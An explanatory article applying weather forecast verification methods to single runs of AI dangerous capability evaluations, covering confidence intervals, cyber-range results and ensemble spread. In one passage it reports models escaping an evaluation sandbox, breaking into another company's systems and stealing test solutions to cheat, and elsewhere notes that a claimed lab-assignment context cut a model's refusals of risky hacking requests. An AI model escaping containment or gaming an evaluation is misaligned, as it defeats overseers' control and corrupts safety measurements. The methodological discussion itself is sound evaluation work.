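# What weather forecast verification implies for reading single runs of dangerous capability evaluations

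## What does forecast verification check, and what in an AI evaluation corresponds to a forecast?

Forecast verification means checking forecasts against what later happened. Meteorologists developed many of its methods, since they issue forecasts every day and learn the outcome soon afterwards. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run them, often before a new system goes on sale. An evaluation may produce very few results, sometimes only one attempt at one task, from which people draw conclusions about what the system would do elsewhere. Those conclusions resemble forecasts because they concern events nobody has yet observed. The methods meteorologists use to judge forecasts may therefore help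 us judge how much a few test results can support.

### Pairs of forecasts and observations

A verifier compares each forecast with the observation that matches it in time and place, but one such pair rarely shows whether the forecast was good. In *Ensemble Verification I*, a training lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Leutbecher (2024) asks whether a forecast that gave rain a 10% chance was good if it then rained. Trainees can answer yes, no or "I don't know". The sensible answer is "I don't know", because a 10% chance means rain on about one such day in ten, and this may have been that day. Only a long series of days with the same forecast could show whether rain fell on roughly a tenth of them, although a single wet day would be enough to refute a forecast of 0%.

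With many pairs, the verifier can count. The online guide *Forecast verification*, which meteorologists maintain, has a made-up year of daily yes-or-no rain forecasts:

| | Rain observed | No rain observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

Dividing the four inner counts by 365 gives the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, p(f, x), which is the share of days on which forecast *f* and observation *x* occurred together. Murphy and Winkler (1987) built their whole account of verification on this distribution in *A general framework for forecast verification*. It contains all the information relevant to how well forecasts matched events, except the order of the days.

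Murphy and Winkler also showed two ways to split p(f, x). The first starts from the forecast and uses p(f, x) = p(x | f) × p(f), where p(x | f) is the frequency of an observation among the days with a given forecast. In the table, forecasters announced rain on 33% of days, and rain followed on 68% of those, so rain was both forecast and observed on 22% of all days. The second starts from the event and uses p(f, x) = p(f | x) × p(x). Rain fell on 29% of days, and forecasters had announced it on 78% of those, which is again 22% of all days. Someone deciding tonight whether to trust a forecast of rain needs the 68%, while someone asking after a flood whether the forecasters usually give warning needs the 78%.

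The whole table is worth keeping because a single summary score, though easier to report, can hide large differences between forecasting systems. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) shows this with 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City. Two computer-based systems had almost the same average error, 3.35 and 3.38 degrees Fahrenheit. But they differed greatly in how they forecast large day-to-day changes, which are rare and are the cases where a warning matters most. The temperature changed by about 20 degrees or more from one day to the next on 42 occasions. One system forecast a change of that size 21 times, and the other did so 34 times.

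Estimating the full table takes a lot of data. If two forecasting systems can each give 11 different values, and the observation can also take 11 values, a complete comparison has 11 × 11 × 11 − 1 = 1,330 separate quantities to estimate. Brooks and Doswell had 590 cases, so they had to group their temperatures into five-degree bins. Observations also contain errors, since gauges can misread and a gauge in one field may represent the next field badly. Verifiers mostly ignore these errors, according to the guide. This is acceptable when the errors in the observations are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts.

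### What makes a forecast good

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, writes that this scheme is still the guiding reference for weather services, even now that many forecasts come from machine learning.

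If a forecaster thinks the chance of snow is 30% but announces 60% to be on the safe side, the forecast is inconsistent, whether or not it snows. Consistency is the only kind of goodness entirely within the forecaster's control. Outsiders can rarely check it, as Brooks and Doswell point out, because they don't know what the forecaster thought.

The quality of a forecast and its value differ more often than one would expect. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but helps almost nobody. A forecast that puts isolated thunderstorms in the wrong spots within the right region will score badly on most measures, but may still be very useful to whoever writes the public warning. Another example in the guide is fog at airports, where the consequences of missing a fog are so serious that forecasting it too often can be the better policy, even if it produces many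 false alarms.

### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's overview of practice among its member AI companies, treats threat modelling as the foundation of an evaluation. Developers and outside experts first work out who might cause harm, by what route, and where an AI system could help. The experts might conclude, for example, that novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill.

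The evaluators then build tasks to stand in for that scenario. A task can be a set of biology questions, a mock network to break into, or a harmless laboratory procedure that novices carry out with and without the model's help. To attempt a task, the model needs a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and computing budget that the evaluators use to test it. The evaluators also work on elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's best performance. A person or a program then scores each attempt.

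Developers use the scores in different kinds of assessment. In a relative assessment, they compare a new model with an older one already considered safe enough to release. If the new model is consistently weaker, they infer that it adds little risk. A bottleneck assessment tests for the skill that experts think is holding attackers back. A threat simulation, the most demanding kind, has people or models work through a large part of the threat scenario from end to end. The Forum notes that quick automated tests often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do, and that slower studies with human participants give better evidence about the real world.

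Evaluation results help developers decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name these thresholds in advance, as capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. One threshold in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use them. The threshold doesn't specify a test score, so somebody has to judge whether, say, 62% on a set of virology questions means the model can "significantly help" such people.

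Earlier frameworks made the step look more mechanical. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first policy paired capability levels with required safeguards and promised a pause if the company could not put those safeguards in place in time. Before the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it recommends that developers make strong arguments for safety instead. Test scores now serve as evidence in an argument about what the model can do.

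### Three things that "single run" can mean

Evaluators who report a "single run" may have any of three things in mind, and each leaves something different unrepeated.

In the narrowest sense, a run is one attempt by one system at one task, from start to finish, in one setup. If the system breaks into a mock network, the evaluator knows that it did so on that occasion.

A single run can also be one pass through a suite of tasks. Suppose a model tries each of 40 hacking tasks once and solves 12, for a score of 30%. That is 40 attempts in total but only one per task, so nobody knows whether the model would solve the same 12 on a second pass. The average also leans towards whatever kind of task is most common in the suite, a problem familiar to verifiers who pool forecasts from many places. If 30 of the 40 tasks are easy web exploits, the 30% mostly reflects how the model does on easy web exploits.

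Lastly, a single run can be a whole testing campaign, in which one team works with one version of a model for a few days or weeks before release. The team may make ten passes through all 40 tasks, 400 attempts in total, and still have tried only one set of tools and one computing budget. More passes would make the estimate for that setup more precise, but they would not show how well the model would do with a better setup.

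The objection that "they only ran it once" may be strong or weak, depending on the conclusion being drawn. Four hundred attempts are plenty for some conclusions, but they amount to one trial of one approach if the conclusion is that no attacker could do better with the same model.

### The claim is the forecast

No published work appears to fully compare the two fields, so the correspondences below are inferences from their literatures rather than findings reported in either.

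According to Ben-Bouallègue's short history of the field, meteorologists have since the early twentieth century split their work into a diagnostic step, in which they establish the current state of the atmosphere, and a prognostic step, in which they work out how that state will develop. This division suggests that an evaluation run belongs to the diagnostic step, as an observation like this morning's pressure reading. The forecast is the claim somebody then makes about cases beyond the runs, and the verifying observation is the later outcome that would bear the claim out. The word "run" can obscure this match, because a run of a computer model in meteorology produces a forecast, while a run in an AI evaluation produces a data point.

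Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar place from the theory of educational testing. They argue that evaluators present scores as direct measurements of capability when the scores are really inferences to it, and that each inference rests on some theory of what being capable means. The simplest theory, which most AI evaluations adopt without mentioning it, treats a score as a true value plus random error. If the error is random, repetition cures it. Jo and Wilson think this fails for AI models, and they write the observed score on item *i* as

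φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the capability the evaluator wants to measure, and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are systematic shifts. The shift s(xᵢ) comes from how the task is phrased, r(h) from settings such as the randomness of the model's output, and g(c) from context such as the instructions that precede the task. The dots stand for any other shifts. Repeating the same run a thousand times will average away εᵢ but leave every other term unchanged. The result will be a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, unless the claim is only about that phrasing, those settings and that context.

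Murphy's distinctions carry over fairly easily if we treat a developer's claim as the forecast. The claim is consistent if it matches what the developer's own staff believe after seeing the results, which outsiders will find as hard to check as a weather forecaster's beliefs. Its quality depends on whether later events bear it out. It has value if it leads to better decisions about safeguards. A correct announcement that some small, old model cannot design a pathogen is like the Sahara forecast, accurate but of little value. An example closer to the airport fog forecast is Anthropic's determination, announced in a February 2026 notice, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it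 had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That is a reasonable way to act on a forecast of doubtful quality when a miss would do serious harm.

AI evaluation mostly lacks the four-cell table of forecasts and outcomes. A weather service collects 365 forecast-outcome pairs a year at every station. Filling in the same table for capability claims would require many claims of the form "this model can" or "this model cannot", each paired with a later finding about whether the model could. Many such claims exist, but whether there are later findings to pair with them depends on what was claimed.

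### Five claims and what would verify them

People make claims of very different scope based on one successful attempt at a hacking task. They may also take a failed attempt to mean that the model lacks the capability.

| Claim | Verifying observation | Does it arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| The system succeeded once | The record of the run | Yes, at once |
| It would succeed again at some rate | More runs in the same harness | Yes, if someone pays for them |
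| It would succeed in another harness | Runs in that harness | Only for the harnesses that someone builds |
| It would succeed against real targets | An attempt on a real target | Rarely, and seldom by design |
| The capability is absent | No finite set of failures is enough; one success refutes it | Never in full |

The claim that a system succeeded once is hardly a forecast. It reports an observation, which can be wrong if the success was measured incorrectly. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the models took test solutions from those systems and used them to cheat on the evaluation. A score sheet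 from such a run would wrongly show success at the assigned task, so someone has to read the record of the run.

AI evaluators have a clear advantage over meteorologists in checking claims about a rate of success in the same setup. They can run the same model on the same task a hundred times, limited only by money and time. Meteorologists can't replay last Tuesday's weather to see how often it would have rained.

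When the claim also covers runs in another harness, the systematic terms in Jo and Wilson's equation begin to matter. In an October 2024 review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning before it answers). The company added that it believed the risk of having seriously underestimated the models was low. That belief was a forecast about runs in a harness it had not used. Anthropic could easily check the forecast by adding the techniques and rerunning the tests. A claim about every harness is much broader and harder to check, because after release thousands of users build their own, with tools the developer never tried.

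Evaluators mostly cannot check whether a model would succeed against a real target, because no responsible tester would let a model loose on a working hospital network or ask volunteers to make a pathogen. They use stand-ins instead, and the choice of stand-in can change the result. CSIS compares two biology studies, both of which used stand-ins. In one, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. An evaluator who had seen only the written protocols might well have forecast success in the laboratory. The trial could have missed a real effect that was too small to detect with 153 people, but it shows that evaluators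 need separate evidence that help with written protocols leads to success in the laboratory.

The break-in at Hugging Face is one of the few cases that provided a verifying observation, though nobody planned it. It confirmed any earlier claim, based on simulated networks, that such models could compromise a real company's working systems. But the event fills only one cell of the four-cell table. We can't calculate a rate from it, because nobody published a count of the times similar models looked for a way out and failed, or never looked. Observations that reach the public only when something spectacular happens can show that a thing is possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

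A few thresholds name something observable. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as crossed if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at double the earlier rate, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The rate could conceivably be measured, but the cause remains a matter of judgement. The threshold for novice weapon-makers names nothing comparable to measure. It concerns what people could do with the model's help, and observing that directly would mean seeing a novice make such a weapon, which everyone hopes never happens.

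Safety frameworks have relied most heavily on claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since a developer who can show this needs no special safeguards against it. These claims are also the hardest to verify. A forecast of no rain specifies a place and a date, so it can be checked by the next evening, but "This model cannot help a novice build a weapon" specifies neither. One success would refute that claim, as one wet day refutes a 0% forecast of rain, but every failed run is equally compatible with the claim, a poor harness, or a badly worded task.

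In practice, developers avoid this problem by making narrower claims. Of the Frontier Model Forum's assessment types, a relative assessment might claim that a model scores below last year's on certain biology tests, and a bottleneck assessment that novices with the model still fail at a particular laboratory step. More testing can support or overturn either claim. An evaluator could go further and word the claim like a weather forecast, for instance that no team of five novices, with this model, a stated set of tools and eight weeks, will complete a named harmless procedure. Such a claim can be proved wrong by a known date. Even if it holds, no run establishes that the capability is absent, and Anthropic's framework leaves that conclusion to argument.

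## How much can one run show about how often a model succeeds?

Until somebody pays for more runs, evaluators have to judge a model's success rate from the few they have. Suppose a model would succeed in a share *p* of a very long series of runs. If every run has this same chance and no run affects another, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs succeed. For a model with p = 0.3, three successes is the most likely result of ten runs, yet it happens only 27% of the time. About 15% of the time the model will succeed once or not at all, and about as often it will succeed five times or more.

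### Which success rates fit a result?

An evaluator, by contrast, knows *k* and *n* and must estimate *p*. The usual method is an exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the success rate at which a result at least this good would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a result at least this bad would happen 2.5% of the time.

A model succeeds in a single run with probability *p*, so after one success the 95% confidence interval for *p* starts at 2.5%. It extends to 100% because a model that always succeeds would have produced the same result. After one failure, the interval runs from 0 to 97.5%.

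The calculation is nearly as easy when every run has the same result. The chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is *p*¹², which equals 0.025 when *p* is 0.735. The chance of ten failures in ten runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 0.025 when *p* is 0.308. For a mixed result, a computer has to search for the two ends of the range. After three successes in ten runs, the range goes from 6.7%, where three or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, to 65%, where three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

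| Successes | Lowest rate that fits | Highest rate that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0 of 1 | 0% | 97.5% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% | 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% | 100% |

Intervals from this method contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. By the same method, one wet day after a 10% forecast of rain is consistent with any chance of rain from 2.5% upwards, so it can't show that the forecast was wrong.

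The calculation assumes that the evaluator chose the number of runs beforehand and reported all of them. If an evaluator tries 40 times and reports only the one success, the actual result is 1 in 40, and the highest success rate that fits it is 13%. A reader who doesn't know about the other 39 runs would calculate the highest rate as 100%.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after their release, publishes the number of runs behind many of its results. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

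In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. From the table, the true success rate could be anywhere from one in 15 to about two in three. AISI also reported partial progress, which a count of full successes leaves out. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

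AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes this checkpoint as stronger than the earlier one. The checkpoint is the only change that AISI mentions. Each run in both tests had the same limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

Chance alone could easily produce a rise from three successes to six. Fisher's exact test takes the nine successes in 20 runs as given and counts the ways they could have fallen between the two checkpoints. There are 167,960 ways to spread nine successes over 20 runs, and in 62,120 of them the split is at least as uneven as three and six. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this wide would therefore appear 37% of the time.

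Even so, AISI is probably right about the newer checkpoint, because it had other evidence. Its second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint did not complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 runs. This difference is not conclusive by itself, because if the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, a split of none and three would occur by chance about 21% of the time. But the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, and most people would expect a later version of a model to be better.

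OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an account of AISI's first report on the model. AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. AISI may have tested another variant, since a later article in The Decoder labels the model on AISI's new chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". A new batch of ten runs with the original model could also have produced the extra success.

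The counts are too small to support the word "matches" in The Decoder's title. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts are consistent with any success rate from 3% to 56%, and Mythos Preview's three are consistent with any rate from 7% to 65%. The models could be equally good, or one could succeed five times as often as the other. On AISI's hardest short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on its expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview's score therefore differed by about 4 points between the two reports, more than the roughly 3-point gap between the models, though AISI may have changed the set of tasks in between.

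### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no way in planted by its builders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), but the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which puts its success rate in this setup between 74% and 100%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, which gives a lower limit of 72%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth run short. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the lower limit to about 62%. It makes sense to leave the run out, since the fault had nothing to do with the model, but readers can check that decision only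 because AISI disclosed it.

Very few runs are needed to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the difference is so large. If Sol had made only three runs and failed them all, the chance of equally good models producing that split, with all three failures in the 15 combined runs falling to Sol, would be 1 in 455. The two Astra models are harder to rank by success rate because neither failed, but they differ in time and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which took about a third of the median time.

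The interval of 74% to 100% applies to success under the test's conditions, some of which made the task easier. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI considers that they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. Nobody was monitoring the network for intruders. Other conditions may have made the task harder, since the models had no internet access and a real company's larger network would have offered more ways in.

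Every run started the model with a foothold inside the network, so repeating the test 12 times did not correct for that advantage. Twelve more runs would have raised the lower limit on the success rate to about 86%, but only for a model that starts with the same foothold. AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

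### Why a success counts for more than a failure

One success rules out success rates below 2.5%, and one failure rules out rates above 97.5%, so each narrows the range by the same amount. But a success matters more to someone worried about misuse, who mostly wants to know whether the model succeeds often enough to be useful to an attacker. An attacker who can try again doesn't need a high success rate.

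If each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, all *k* attempts fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ. At least one therefore succeeds with chance

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. Even a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. Cost may not be a great obstacle to repeated attempts, since a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168.

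Uncertainty about *p* makes the result of this formula uncertain too. Three successes in ten runs fit a success rate of 6.7%, which would give someone with ten attempts a 50% chance of at least one success. They also fit a rate of 65%, which would make at least one success practically certain. Even ten failures in ten runs fit any rate up to 31%, and at 31% someone making ten further attempts would have a 97.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

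The formula can exaggerate the benefit of retrying, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Suppose a model always breaks into 30% of networks and never into the rest. Its average success rate is 30%, but ten attempts on any one network are no better than one. Mythos Preview's mixed results on The Last Ones show that retrying can work on that network, but not that it would work on others. AISI's test also had no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company that notices a failed break-in may lock the intruder out before the next attempt.

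### Are capability tests existence proofs?

One could argue that success rates don't matter for dangerous capabilities. A single genuine success might show that the model can do the task, just as an existence proof in mathematics shows that something exists without showing how common it is. An attacker who can retry would eventually succeed too. On this view, arguing over whether the rate is 7% or 65% would waste time and money.

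This argument is right for claims that a model *can* do something. After Mythos Preview succeeded three times on The Last Ones, AISI concluded that it was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. That conclusion would have held with one success and nine failures. It depends on whether the success was real and whether the range resembles such systems, and more runs wouldn't help answer either question. AISI similarly describes the Zero Energy results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

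OpenAI's safety framework also defines Critical, its top threshold for hacking, by what a model can do. For example, a model reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI regards its Zero Energy results as support for OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and a single success could have supplied much of that support.

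The argument can't be used to show that a model *cannot* do something, because no number of failures can prove that. For example, AISI warned that Mythos Preview's early failures on Cooling Tower didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. A later checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower. AISI also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on Zero Energy, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

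Developers sometimes avoid claiming that a model lacks a capability. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level because the model's preliminary results were so strong. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. That lower rating depends on a judgement about what those models couldn't do, so it needs evidence about how often they fail and how hard the testers tried. How many failures would justify such a judgement also depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

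Success rates are also a better basis for comparing models than the number of challenges solved at least once, which grows with the number of attempts. A weak model with 50 attempts can beat a stronger one with five. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, includes both measures. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, which shows that it can solve those 20. On longer attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

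The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave each model three runs on each of 36 long programming and machine-learning tasks, and scored every run from 0 to 1 by how far the model had improved a working but poor solution. The tasks don't test dangerous capabilities as such, though some resemble the work of automating AI research. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.50 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.46, but if only the best of the three runs counts, Kimi leads by 0.60 to 0.59. Taking the best run favours erratic models because it counts their unusually good runs and ignores their bad ones. Across the 11 main models, those whose scores varied more from run to run also gained more from this method, with a correlation of 0.84.

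Trends are repeated comparisons, so they have the same weakness. If people mark progress by the first model to complete a task, the date depends partly on how many attempts each model had. On The Last Ones, AISI gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 ten runs each at the full token limit, but gave some older models only five. A model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs, but only a 41% chance in five. The difference in runs probably didn't decide which model was first, because the runner-up completed far fewer steps than Mythos Preview, but it could if the models were closer in ability.

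AISI bases its main trend on success rates. It estimates the length of hacking task, measured by how long an expert would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. But the method breaks down when models almost never fail. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so the results set a lower limit on the length of task it can handle but hardly any upper limit. Similarly, 12 successes out of 12 don't rule out a success rate of 100%. Measuring a trend requires tasks that the best models still sometimes fail.

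### One pass through many tasks

Many evaluators spread their runs across tasks instead of repeating tasks. Whether that is enough depends on how much a model's score varies between runs of the same task. In *AutoLab*, the gap between a model's best and worst score on the same task averaged 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.6, the most stable model. The average gap was between 0.28 and 0.34 for the four models whose scores varied most relative to their averages. A single run of one of these four could therefore score almost anywhere in a range about a third as wide as the scale. Xu and colleagues call rankings of these models based on single runs "highly unreliable".

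That is true of single tasks, but an average over the whole set varies much less between runs. For Kimi K2.6, one of the noisiest models, the standard deviation between runs of the same task averaged 0.19. If the runs are independent, averaging over 36 tasks divides this by 6, the square root of 36, so the average from one pass would have a standard error of about 0.03, or a little more if the noise is concentrated in a few tasks. One pass would almost certainly have put Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 0.68, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50, but it could not have reliably separated Kimi K2.6 at 0.46 from GLM-5 at 0.43.

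Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (November 2026) use the same reasoning to defend single runs. In *CyberDualEval*, they tested whether ten models help with legitimate security work while refusing requests that would help an attacker. They made three requests about each of 430 software vulnerabilities, ranging from explaining the flaw to building a working attack. They write in the limitations section that, for lack of resources, they ran each model once on each of the 1,290 requests and "do not report error bars". They argue that the main results are still meaningful because averaging over many tasks dilutes the effect of any one random answer.

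This defence holds up well for the main results. One of these is a threat score, the share of risky requests that a model both agreed to and completed, which the team could check for 162 requests. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 41% (exact interval about 34% to 49%) and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 22% (about 16% to 29%), so the gap is very unlikely to be an accident of one pass. The intervals are probably wider than this comparison needs, because a second pass would give nearly the same total if a model always completes some requests and never completes others. The three models with freely downloadable weights scored between 59% and 64%, too close together for one pass to rank them.

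The defence is weaker where the team divided the tasks into small groups. In a side experiment, they gave models a working demonstration of a flaw and measured whether this made them more likely to build a full attack. For one group of 24 tasks, DeepSeek's model succeeded 14 times without the demonstration and 17 times with it, a difference that could easily be luck. For the 27 tasks with the most dangerous demonstrations, its successes rose from 15 to 26, which is hard to explain by luck.

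Averaging also does not remove shifts caused by how the requests are worded. For 50 of the vulnerabilities, Saebo and colleagues added a few sentences to the requests about who was asking and why. When the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment for a graduate course, the share of risky requests that GPT-5.6 Terra refused fell from 54.5% to 20.8%.

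## What does the spread across runs show, and what does it leave out?

As Jo and Wilson's equation shows, repeating a test can't reveal the effect of anything the evaluator keeps fixed, such as the wording of the task. Weather forecasters face an extreme form of this problem. A conventional computer model of the atmosphere produces the same forecast every time it starts from identical data, so the agreement is no evidence that the forecast is right. Forecasters therefore deliberately change things between runs.

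### How an ensemble forecast works

A set of forecasts made this way is an ensemble, and each forecast in it is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and its American counterpart began producing ensembles routinely in 1992, as Kocsis and Baran (2026) describe in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*. The European Centre now issues a 51-member ensemble four times a day, with forecasts for up to 15 days ahead.

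Forecasters begin with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The estimate always contains errors, because instruments are imperfect and large parts of the atmosphere have no instruments. Small errors at the start can grow into large ones within days, so forecasters prepare dozens of slightly different starting states, all plausible given the observations, and run the model from each.

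The model is also a source of error. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 9 kilometres wide in the European Centre's 15-day forecasts, so a whole thunderstorm can fit inside one. The model can't simulate such a storm directly, so it approximates the storm's effects with simplified formulas. Forecasters can vary these formulas from member to member so that the ensemble also reflects uncertainty about the physics.

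The members drift apart as the forecast reaches further ahead. Forecasters usually measure their spread by the standard deviation. If five members predict wind speeds of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 14 metres per second, their mean is 8 and their spread is about 3.8. A forecaster would be more confident if all five lay between 7 and 9, but only past forecasts can show whether that confidence is justified.

### Two checks on the spread

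One check compares the spread with the error of the ensemble mean. If the wind in the example turns out to be 11 metres per second, the mean of 8 was wrong by 3. A single day proves little, but over many days the typical error should match the typical spread. In a well-calibrated ensemble, as Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) explain in *Verification*, nobody could tell the real weather apart from a random draw from the forecast distribution. If that distribution has variance σ², the weather differs from its centre by σ² on average, in squared terms. The mean of *M* members misses the centre by a further σ²/M, so

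average squared error of the ensemble mean = σ² × (1 + 1/M)

The variance among the members also averages σ². With 50 members, the two quantities should therefore agree to within 2%. If the errors are much larger than the spread, the ensemble is overconfident.

The other check is the rank histogram. For each day, the verifier sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the observation falls among them. In the example, 11 falls between 9 and 14, which is the fifth of six possible places. The histogram shows how often the observation falls in each place over many days, and it should be flat if the weather behaves like one more member. When the spread is too small, the observation falls below the lowest member or above the highest too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. Too much spread produces a hump in the middle, and forecasts that are consistently too high or too low produce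 a slope.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen illustrate the U shape with simulated forecasts that have only three-quarters of the spread they should. About 22% of observations then fall in the outer regions, which have a combined forecast probability of 10%.

With *M* members there are M + 1 places, and two of them lie outside the range of the ensemble. A well-calibrated ensemble should therefore miss the observation entirely with probability

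2/(M + 1)

which is 4% for 50 members. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It requires only that the results are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that there are no ties.

The formula therefore works for AI runs as well. If an evaluator makes ten runs in one setup, an eleventh run in the same setup has an 18% chance of scoring below the worst or above the best of the ten. After three runs, the chance for the next one is 50%, so a three-run range such as "the model completed between 12 and 19 steps" does not establish the model's limits.

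Ties make the formula useless for tests that record only success or failure, because a new run can't fall outside a range that already includes both. The formula suits graded scores, such as the number of steps completed in an attack. An evaluator could use it as a forecaster would, by making ten runs in one harness and comparing them with a run in a harness somebody else built. If, over many such comparisons, the run from the other harness fell outside the range much more than 18% of the time, the spread within the evaluator's own harness would be too small to represent other people's results.

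### Repeating a setup and changing it

Repeating one setup captures only the variation caused by randomness in the language model's sampling of words. The evaluator also has to vary the prompts, harness, token budget, checkpoint, tasks and graders to capture variation from those sources.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's success rate differs from setup to setup with standard deviation σ_b, and results within one setup vary with variance σ_w². If the evaluator picks *m* setups at random and makes *n* runs in each, the variance of the overall average is

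σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn)

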